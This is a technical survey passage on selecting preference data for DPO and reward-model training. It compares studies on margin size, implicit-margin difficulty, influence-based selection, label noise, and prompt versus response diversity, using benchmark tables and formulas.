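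*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case in which the gap between two models did not help. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of the 3B version lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. For seven pairs of models, the paper also checks labels that prefer the larger model's answer against known answers. On most prompts both answers were wrong, so correctness could not settle which was better. Where exactly one answer was right, the label favored it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for the search models, but only about two thirds of the time for the reasoning models.

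### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

The capability gap between two models is a poor guide to the quality gap within any particular pair of their responses. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, therefore distinguish the generator-level delta, the difference in capability between the two models, from the sample-level delta, the difference in quality within one pair. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on up to 16,500 math problems. A judge rated the reasoning in each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and step coherence (whether each step follows from the last).

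To vary the generator-level gap, they took every rejected response from the small model s1-3B and the chosen responses from increasingly capable models. Scores on math tests hardly changed, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at math. Scores on science and coding tests, which differ from the training data, rose with the gap. The average sample-level gap also widened. For step coherence, it rose from 0.96 points with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

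Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement on science and coding to the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. But the same model produced the rejected responses throughout, so the gap widened only because the chosen responses improved. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of higher-quality chosen responses.

They also experimented with individual pairs, taking all responses from one model and pairing them in every combination of right and wrong final answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on math before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse improved its score. The correctness of the final answer is therefore a poor measure of the useful gap in reasoning data, although differences this small could partly be noise.

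The sample-level gap was more useful for choosing which pairs to train on. With responses from s1-32B and s1-3B, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap on any one quality gave a score within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard math problems. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion. Lee and colleagues compare these subsets with the full set and the untrained model, but not with random subsets of equal size, so the subsets may have done well partly because DPO needs few pairs here, however they are chosen.

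### When a wider gap is worse

If a wide gap helps because it makes labels reliable, widening it further should eventually bring no benefit. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that widening the gap can do harm. They varied annotations, instructions and response pairs one at a time, always training Tülu-3-8B-SFT for one epoch of plain DPO with the same settings. Responses came from a pool of 17 models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 9.

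He and colleagues compared small (1 point), moderate (2 or 3 points) and large (4 or more points) gaps, using the same number of pairs for each. Training on moderate gaps gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than training on small gaps and 5.42 points higher than training on large ones. On Arena-Hard, the advantage was only 0.2 points over small gaps but 11.8 over large ones. They suggest that small gaps contain more noise, while large gaps make the comparison too easy and lead to overfitting. Similarly, the largest margins did not produce the best of Wang and colleagues' reward models.

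Other differences in the large-gap pairs could also explain the gains. He and colleagues do not report holding the chosen scores constant in this test. A gap of at least 4 requires a rejected response that scores 5 or less. Sixteen of the 17 models average between 5.45 and 7.13, but Phi-3-mini averages 3.59, so it probably supplied a disproportionate share of these rejected responses. The trained model could then have learned to avoid Phi-3-mini's style instead of poor answers in general.

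This result does not contradict the success of Deng and colleagues' selection, because they compared the largest positive margins with random, near-zero and negative ones but had no group with moderate positive margins. The threshold of 0.55 in Geng and colleagues' experiments is a dataset average on a five-point scale from GPT-4o, whereas the 2 to 3 points in *AIR* describe single pairs on a ten-point scale from a different judge, so neither number can serve as a general rule.

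Equal numbers of pairs matter in such tests because a strict cutoff discards data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum rating gaps of one to five points in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons between its own responses and a teacher's. Raising the minimum from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, while the average for rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92. Results from such a test therefore reflect the amount of data and the quality of the rejected responses as well as the gap.

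### Absolute scores at a fixed gap

He and colleagues also kept the distribution of score gaps the same and varied the absolute scores. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. This effect is larger than any they found for the gap, and the margin view cannot explain it. With the gap fixed, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones, so the effect isn't due to the chosen responses alone.

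The finding seems to conflict with the delta learning hypothesis, but the two studies may cover different ranges of the same relationship between response quality and gains. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own responses average 6.69 on this scale, so a chosen response that scores 6 or less is worse than the student's average. Geng and colleagues also found weaker gains when chosen responses fell well below the student's level. The benchmarks differ too, since *AIR* relies largely on judged chat responses, where polish counts, while most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks check for correct answers.

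He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, using 14,000 pairs. Selecting moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and selecting higher absolute scores raised it by a further 1.36. The order of the steps could affect these figures. Moderate gaps and high scores remained preferable when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced Llama as the annotator.

### When the source gives away the label

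A wide gap can also fail to help because the label reveals which model wrote each response. He et al. tested this by mixing on-policy responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT with off-policy responses from other models. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response worked best, where either could be the chosen one. These mixed pairs beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56.

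The advantage disappeared when the source determined the label. The table gives the average over Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 16.9 |
| One from each source, either can be chosen | 29.4 |
| On-policy always chosen | 23.4 |
| Off-policy always chosen | 15.9 |

In the last two settings, the chosen responses scored high and the rejected ones scored low, but the model still did much worse than with mixed roles. When off-policy responses were always chosen, it ended below its starting point. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial features of the source, and that always rejecting its own responses suppressed its normal behaviour.

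Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this also threatens data from a fixed pair of models. Suppose the chosen model uses some irrelevant feature, such as headings, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. If the models generate their responses independently, a rule that looks only at this feature predicts the label with accuracy

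$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time without using any information about quality. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the same two models answer them. A larger pool of models weakens the cue if the models that use headings are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, but the cue remains if better models use more headings.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on two kinds of preference data built from the same prompts. Its original data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. New responses from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Because the original data used both more models and a judge, this comparison can't separate their effects. In a further experiment, they added models but still labelled responses by model size. This recovered part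 of the loss for most of the models they trained, which suggests that variety of sources matters in itself.

Geng and colleagues found the opposite for the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which averaged 55.0 with their fixed pair and 54.8 with its original preference data. The student's size and the choice of generating models could both explain the disagreement. In some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-7B, both responses are probably far better than a 1B model's own, and Geng and colleagues found that training on such pairs did harm.

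## The view that informative pairs explain the gains

When He and colleagues found that pairs with very wide gaps made poor training data, they suggested that the comparisons were too easy. The informativeness view starts from the same idea, that a pair helps only if the model still has something to learn from it. The DPO gradient supports this, because its weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is close to zero for any pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide implicit margin, whatever the external margin. On this view, a developer with a limited budget for labels or computing should spend it on pairs that are uncertain, hard or influential. These criteria differ and can lead to opposite choices of pairs.

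### Uncertainty, difficulty and influence

Uncertainty is about a label that nobody has collected yet. If the implicit margin between two unlabelled responses is $m$, the model predicts that the first is better with probability $p=\sigma(m)$. The uncertainty is the entropy of that prediction:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $m=0$ and 0.28 bits when $m$ is either +3 or −3.

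Difficulty measures how badly the model ranks a pair, assuming the label is correct. The usual measure is the signed implicit margin $m$, where a lower value means a harder pair. Another is the DPO loss on a pair held out of training, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.05 at a margin of +3, 0.69 at zero and 3.05 at −3. For a single model, the two measures rank pairs in the same order of difficulty. A pair with a margin of −3 is very hard but not uncertain, because the model ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one.

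Influence is the effect of training on one pair on the model's loss on other pairs. The direct way to find it is to train the model with and without the pair, which is far too expensive to repeat for every pair. A common approximation takes the dot product of two gradients, one for the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ and one for the pair's own loss $\ell$. For DPO it becomes

$$I=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell=\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big\langle -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}},\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

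A small training step on the pair lowers the validation loss if $I$ is positive and raises it if $I$ is negative. A hard pair has a large weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, so it can be very helpful or very harmful, depending on the direction of its update.

### Early work on annotation budgets and dataset metrics

Researchers first used implicit margins to save on labelling. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained LLaMA-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then had it generate eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts. They sent only one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt for labelling. Choosing the pair with the smallest implicit margin worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the largest worked worst. The same order held when they took one random pair per prompt and selected among prompts. In that test, adding the 5,000 pairs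 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate.

The model's own predictions matched the new labels for 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin pairs, so the small margins did indicate uncertainty. The labels came from a reward model, PairRM, which was also the main judge of the results, so no label was wrong by that standard. The experiment therefore supports choosing uncertain pairs when labels are reliable, but it doesn't test this choice with unreliable labels.

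In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) instead proposed metrics for comparing whole datasets used to train reward models. Effective sample size describes how much accuracy improves as the dataset grows. Size was a poor guide to value, as 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic HH. Noise invariance is the share of peak accuracy that remains after some of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Flipping moved their predictions towards 50% but seldom reversed them. For example, if annotators prefer a response 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces this to 66%, so the labels still favour the same response.

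Their third metric, information content, is the dissimilarity of the two responses' embeddings. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with at least a billion. The metric's usefulness therefore depended on the model, even though the metric is computed from the text alone.

### Selecting the smallest implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied the difficulty measure to data that already had labels. They computed implicit margins with a DPO-trained Llama 3 model, using its SFT version as the reference, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They trained a different model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, on this subset. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.6% before DPO, and the table gives the rates afterward.

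| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences from Reddit) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, but only by about one point. A random 10% already does nearly as well as the full dataset, or better, which explains most of the saving. For reward models, the selected pairs also beat random subsets, though the full dataset did better in three of four cases.

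Qi and colleagues justify the method by the gradient weight, but that argument has two gaps. First, the weight depends on the model being trained, and for that model every implicit margin is zero at the start. Selection with another model can work only if the same pairs are hard for both. Some evidence supports this, as selectors from three model families produced reward models that scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on Skywork, compared with 71.9% for random pairs. Second, the argument holds only if margins are not negative, but the method ranks pairs by signed margin and so first takes the most negative ones, where the selector's ranking is the opposite of the label. Keeping only 5% of SHP gave a reward model accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for 10%. Wrong labels among the most extreme pairs could explain part of that drop, but so could the smaller amount of data.

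Length explains a little of the benefit. The selected pairs were longer than average, and taking the longest 10% of Skywork gave 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from random selection to the full method's 75.9%.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

The main objection to choosing hard pairs is that many of them are hard because their labels are wrong. A model that has learned what good answers look like will rank a mislabelled pair against its label, so selecting pairs with a small implicit margin or a high loss will pick out labelling errors. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs are wrong, and half of the errors fall among the 6,000 hardest pairs. About 10% of the labels in a random subset would be wrong, but 50% of those in the hardest subset would be, which is no better than labelling the pairs at random. The robustness that Shen and colleagues found offers little protection,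 because it concerns errors scattered at random.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, agree that the hardest pairs do harm but dispute the reason. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property. In 40 runs with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, they recorded when the implicit margin of each of 300 test pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. Models learned the pairs in similar orders across runs, despite different training data. The loss on held-out pairs predicted this order with correlations of about 0.93, so they used it as a measure that needs less compute.

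Selective DPO trains six models on random halves of the data, computes each pair's loss using the models that were not trained on it, and discards the pairs with the highest loss. On UltraFeedback, it discards half of the pairs. The table compares its length-controlled win rates with those from reversing labels that contradict the scores of the reward model ArmoRM.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
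|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO with labels corrected by ArmoRM | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO on the easier half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

If wrong labels were the main problem, correcting them should have recovered much of the gain. That it didn't is good but not conclusive evidence against this explanation, because ArmoRM makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K, a small curated dataset, but this did not help. That result rules out only that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled. If 30% of their labels were wrong, flipping all of them would make 70% wrong.

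Their own explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7K, from the easiest pair to the hardest. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion one. Wrong labels should hurt a large model too, so the fact that it can use more of the hard pairs suggests that some of them contain a real but subtle preference. However, hard pairs reduced performance more on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on Argilla-7K, so wrong labels are probably a cause as well as limited capacity.

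The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Selective DPO favours longer responses, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little gain after controlling for length. In tests on LLaMA-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%.

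### Measuring influence directly

Influence can distinguish useful hard pairs from harmful ones because it accounts for the direction of the update. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on the loss over 3,000 validation pairs. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, for several epochs. After each epoch, they divided the pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on one group at a time.

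Training on the group with the lowest influence made the model worse on 300 separate test pairs, as the loss rose and the average implicit margin fell below zero. Training on the group with the highest influence lowered the loss at first, but then the loss rose while the average margin kept growing. This can happen when a few test pairs gain very large margins and the margins of many others shrink. Only training on the middle group steadily improved both measures.

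Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result for high-influence pairs to overfitting to an imperfect validation set. The validation labels come from the same source as the training labels, so they share its biases. If the judge favoured long answers, for example, pairs in which the longer answer was preferred would have high influence. The pairs with the highest influence may therefore be those that best match the patterns in the labels, including the biases.

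The study also found that influence rises with the implicit margin, with a correlation of about 0.67 for the Llama model. If influence depended only on the gradient weight, it would fall as the margin rises. It rises instead because the weight can at most double as the margin goes from zero to a large negative value, while the direction of the update can change the sign of the influence. On average, the pairs that a partly trained model ranks most strongly against their labels are the least helpful for other pairs. This is direct evidence against selecting the pairs with the smallest signed margins.

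Exact influence took about ten hours to compute for 5,000 pairs on the Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quantities that need no gradients. These are the implicit margin and the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. Their selection rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range of both and takes about five minutes. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the 64% of pairs it kept gave a win rate of 88.4% over the SFT model on Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 81.4% for the full dataset and 81.3% for a random 64%.

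They conclude that a pair's value depends on the model as well as the data, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. As evidence, they report that the pairs selected for different Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families. This shows that the selections differ, but training one model on data chosen for another would better test how much the difference matters. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data ordered by difficulty for a 3-billion-parameter one, it did only slightly worse than with its own ordering. Models seem to rank pairs by difficulty fairly similarly but differ in how hard a pair can be before it stops helping.

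### Changing the loss for small-margin pairs

Pang and colleagues propose keeping the hard pairs but training on them differently. They define difficulty by the external margin, using the dataset's existing ratings, so a hard pair is one whose two responses have similar ratings. They first trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels. Win rates fell as the rating gap shrank, which agrees with the margin view.

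They suggest that near-identical responses cause likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with larger gaps, from the widest to the narrowest, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. Imai and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method that learns a distribution for $\beta$. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for different thresholds.

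| Pairs used for supervised fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Rating gap below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Rating gap below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Rating gap below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

At the best threshold, only 7,387 pairs went to supervised fine-tuning. Discarding them instead lowered the length-controlled win rate, so they were of some use. But the benefit depended on the threshold and the benchmark. At a threshold of 1.5, which covers about half the dataset, the length-controlled win rate was almost the same as the starting model's 3.7%. Even at the best threshold, the Arena-Hard score was 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%.

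Supervised fine-tuning does not use the rejected response or the label marking it as worse. The gain therefore shows that small-margin pairs can contain chosen responses worth imitating, but it does not show that the comparison between two similar responses is informative. It is at least as consistent with the view that the quality of chosen responses matters most.

### Why large and small margins can both help

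Selecting pairs with large margins and selecting pairs with small ones have both improved results, partly because researchers use "margin" for different quantities. Those who favor large margins usually mean the external margin, while those who favor small ones usually mean the implicit margin. Deng and colleagues found that the two are only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, so a pair can easily have a large external margin and a small implicit one, in which case both approaches would select it.

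This does not settle the disagreement over implicit margins. Deng and colleagues prefer pairs with large values of both margins, which they combine by Bayesian aggregation, and Selective DPO also keeps pairs with large implicit margins. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues keep pairs with small ones. The timing of selection explains part of this conflict. Before labelling, a small margin can only mean that the model is undecided, but after labelling, a small signed margin can also mean that the model firmly disagrees with the label, which may then be wrong.

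Whether a selection method shows a gain also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a third of the pairs are very hard and often mislabelled, a third are moderately hard, and a third are so easy that the model soon stops learning from them. Dropping the hardest third should improve on the full dataset. If the labels are mostly right, dropping the easiest third should improve on a random subset of the same size. Studies making either comparison would correctly report a gain. The middle group's success in the influence experiments is consistent with this explanation. Qi and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed margins should contain many wrong labels. However, their selector was trained on other data, so its disagreement with a label may have been a poor sign that the label was wrong. Their advantage over random selection was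 also small.

### Testing a clear external margin with a small implicit one

If both margins matter, the best pairs should have a clear difference in quality that the model has not yet learned. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tested this with a measure they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

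The first term is the external margin and the second is the size of the implicit margin. An optimal policy's implicit margins equal the external ones, so the difference estimates how far the model is from optimal. Four invented pairs show why the formula uses absolute values instead of simply subtracting the signed implicit margin.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Signed difference | Alignment potential |
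|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap, model undecided | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Clear gap, already learned | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unclear gap, model undecided | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clear gap, model firmly disagrees | 4 | −3.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The signed difference ranks the last pair first, although either the reward model or the language model must be wrong about it. Huang and colleagues describe a real case in which the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points and the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The signed difference was 11.7, nearly seven times the average, while the alignment potential was 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When they selected the top 10% of pairs by each measure, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on the pairs chosen by alignment potential. However, alignment potential also rejects pairs where the label is right and the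 language model is confidently mistaken, which are the pairs it could learn the most from.

For their main test, they selected 40% of the pairs from datasets with responses generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They then trained each model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Selection by alignment potential beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate for Llama and Gemma respectively, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also beat selection by either a large external margin or a small implicit margin alone. The result held with PairRM in place of ArmoRM, and with DPO in place of SimPO.

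They also prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap between current and optimal margins takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof assumes that the reward is correct and that each response's score can change independently of the others. It therefore supports choosing informative pairs when labels are reliable, but does not cover cases where the reward model is wrong.

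Zhang and colleagues compared alignment potential with other rules in separate DPO experiments. The table gives length-controlled win rates over each model's SFT version.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 77.6% | 78.4% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Filtered by a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
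| Alignment potential | 80.0% | 80.9% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 84.0% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 71.5% |

Alignment potential beat the full dataset in every column, but adding the implicit margin to an external score did not always help. Alignment potential did better than the reward-model filter for Qwen but worse for Llama. One possible reason is that the measure subtracts quantities on different scales. The implicit margin contains $\beta$, so the external margin decides the ranking when $\beta$ is small, and the implicit margin decides it when $\beta$ is large. Huang and colleagues had to tune this balance.

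The implicit term may also help for a reason other than informativeness. Before DPO starts, every ordinary implicit margin is zero, so Huang and colleagues used SimPO's version, which is $\beta$ times a response's average log-probability per token. A small difference in this quantity means that, before DPO, the model assigns the two responses about the same likelihood per token. Huang and Goyal's DCRM also gives higher scores to pairs with a large external margin and a small log-probability difference, but on the grounds that similar responses contain fewer irrelevant differences. Selecting pairs by alignment potential cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it favours the same pairs under both.

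## The view that varied data explains the gains

Rules for choosing informative pairs score each pair separately, so a thousand near-copies of one useful pair would all score highly. But after training on a few of them, the model would have little left to learn from the rest, and most of the money spent on labeling them would be wasted. In a varied dataset, each pair is more likely to teach the model something the other pairs don't.

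Variety also guards against gaps in what a model learns. DPO has no direct way to favour good responses outside its data, and a model may do badly on kinds of prompts that its training never covered. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO on each of five public datasets with the same settings. One, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming tasks. Training on it raised the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. TuluDPO, the much broader preference dataset from Tülu 3, raised both scores, to 67.2% on HumanEval and 57.9% on ARC-Challenge. A narrow dataset doesn't always do such harm, since Qwen 2.5 7B made a similar gain in coding with no loss on the science questions.

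Both arguments apply to responses as well as prompts, and a developer with a fixed budget for labels has to choose between them.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt, keeping the number of labels equal. They took prompts from Anthropic HH, which has two responses to each prompt, and added two more from the older models Curie and Alpaca. One reward model ranked the responses, and a larger one later scored the trained models' answers. If each response needs one label, 24,000 prompts with two responses need as many labels as 12,000 prompts with four.

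Song and colleagues trained some models with supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked response and others with Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which teaches the model to prefer each response to all those ranked below it. The table gives the average reward of the trained models' answers.

| Model and training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
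|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT 1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA 7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA 7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Four responses per prompt also beat two in every comparison that used an eighth of the budget. Song and colleagues conclude that a few prompts are enough to bring out what a model can already do, while extra responses give it clearer comparisons to learn from.

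Supervised fine-tuning trains only on the top response, so it cannot benefit from comparisons. Switching to four responses still improved it by about 2 points on average, as much as it improved PRO. The likely explanation is simply that the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above. Song and colleagues mention this effect. Their experiment is good evidence for sampling more candidates per prompt, but much of the benefit may come from the quality of the chosen response rather than from variety.

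The equal cost is also debatable. An annotator comparing responses in pairs needs up to six comparisons to rank four responses, but only one to rank two. At six comparisons per prompt, the 12,000 prompts with four responses require 72,000 comparisons, three times as many as the 24,000 prompts with two.

### A formula for prompt diversity

Song and colleagues suspected that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their diversity, because prompts in a large dataset repeat one another. They proposed a different measure:

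$$d=r_{\text{unique}}\cdot m^{\,p}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the distinct-2 score of the prompts (the share of their two-word sequences that are distinct), and $p$ is a number below 1, set to 0.5, that makes each further prompt count for less. A set of 12,000 prompts had a $d$ of 18.86, so about 17% of its two-word sequences were distinct.

They then trained OPT 1.3B on 24 subsets of the data, each with 1,500 to 36,000 prompts and two to four responses per prompt. Average reward rose roughly linearly with $d$. For PRO, a linear fit on $d$ had a 77% lower mean squared error than a linear fit on the number of prompts.

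The good fit is weak evidence about diversity, because $d$ includes the size of the dataset. Going from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts multiplies $m^{0.5}$ by almost five, whatever the prompts are about. Reward grows more and more slowly as data is added, so the square root of the size should fit better than the size itself. Testing whether the share of distinct sequences improves the fit would require comparing $d$ with $m^{0.5}$ alone, but Song and colleagues compare it only with $m$. They also chose the exponent to suit the data. They set it to 0.5 empirically, and they suggest finding $p$ by training models on datasets of increasing size and picking the value that gives the best straight line.

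Song and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing two sets of the same size. They built one by starting with 6,000 prompts and adding 6,000 more, choosing each new prompt because it shared few two-word sequences with two prompts already in the set. The other was 12,000 prompts chosen at random. Diversity was 19.75 in the first set and 18.86 in the random one. The six scores, for two training methods and three numbers of responses, differed from those for the random set by between −0.44 and +0.87, with an average of +0.25.

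This result neither confirms nor refutes the formula, because the selection raised $d$ by only 5%. Doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000, which can raise $d$ by up to 41%, improved the same six scores by only 0.9 points on average. The formula therefore predicts only a small change from the selection, and differences of half a point in either direction would hide it.

### Later tests of new prompts

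*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports the opposite result for reward models in mathematics. The experiments use 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. Taking five solutions for every question gives a training set the same size as taking 40 solutions for one eighth of the questions. At equal size, the set with more questions consistently produced the better reward model, and accuracy rose almost linearly as questions were added.

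The two results can both be right. In mathematics a solution is correct or incorrect, so a fortieth solution doesn't give the reward model a better example of a good answer. In Song and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, extra candidates raised the quality of the response that the model imitated. Song and colleagues also tested a smaller range, going from two responses to four, while the mathematics experiments went from five to 40.

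Theory also favours new prompts under some assumptions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the error of RLHF with a limited budget. If every sampled response costs the same, the bound strongly favours spending on prompts. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose we estimate an average reward from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. The variance of the estimate is

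$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nK}$$

where the first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses reduce only the second term. If both variances are 1 and the budget is 12,000 responses, one response to each of 12,000 prompts gives a variance of 2/12,000, while four responses to each of 3,000 prompts give 5/12,000. In practice, a model has to process a new prompt before it can answer, and further responses can reuse that work, so it pays to draw more responses when prompts are expensive to process. The calculation also concerns only the precision of an average. It leaves out the benefit of finding a better top response.

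*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the most relevant experiments on DPO. Training on more pairs, each with a new prompt, noticeably improved performance on several benchmarks. The model developers also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding prompts or responses, by forming more pairs from the four existing responses to each prompt. Although the largest version had six times as many pairs as the smallest, it performed about as well on average, and slightly worse on AlpacaEval and on two tests of reading and mathematics.

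This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the larger UltraFeedback datasets contain no new responses. Their chosen responses are also worse on average. In the standard dataset, the chosen response is always the best of four. Across all six possible pairs, the chosen response is the best in only three, the second best in two and the third best in one. Better coverage of prompts and better chosen responses could both explain why more data helped in Song and colleagues' study but not with UltraFeedback.

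New prompts did not always help either. The Tülu 3 developers compared prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning with unseen prompts from the same sources, and the unseen ones gave only slightly better results. Adding regenerated UltraFeedback data to one mixture raised the average score from 61.59 to 61.83, but adding prompts from another collection, Daring Anteater, lowered it to 61.29. Synthetic preference data for mathematics and code did not improve even the mathematics and coding scores, so covering a subject is not enough if the pairs on it teach the model little.

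*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the same problem at a much larger scale. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a seed set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

### Choosing varied responses before labelling

Generating a response is often cheap compared with having a person judge it. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, made use of this difference. Their method, AEPO, generates many responses to each prompt but sends only a few of them, usually two, to the annotator. It needs no labels to choose them. It embeds all $N$ responses, computes their cosine similarities $u$, and picks the two responses $a$ and $b$ with the highest value of

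$$\bar u(a)+\bar u(b)-\lambda\,u(a,b)$$

where $\bar u(a)$ is the average similarity of $a$ to the other responses. The first two terms favour typical responses. The last term favours two responses that differ from each other, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

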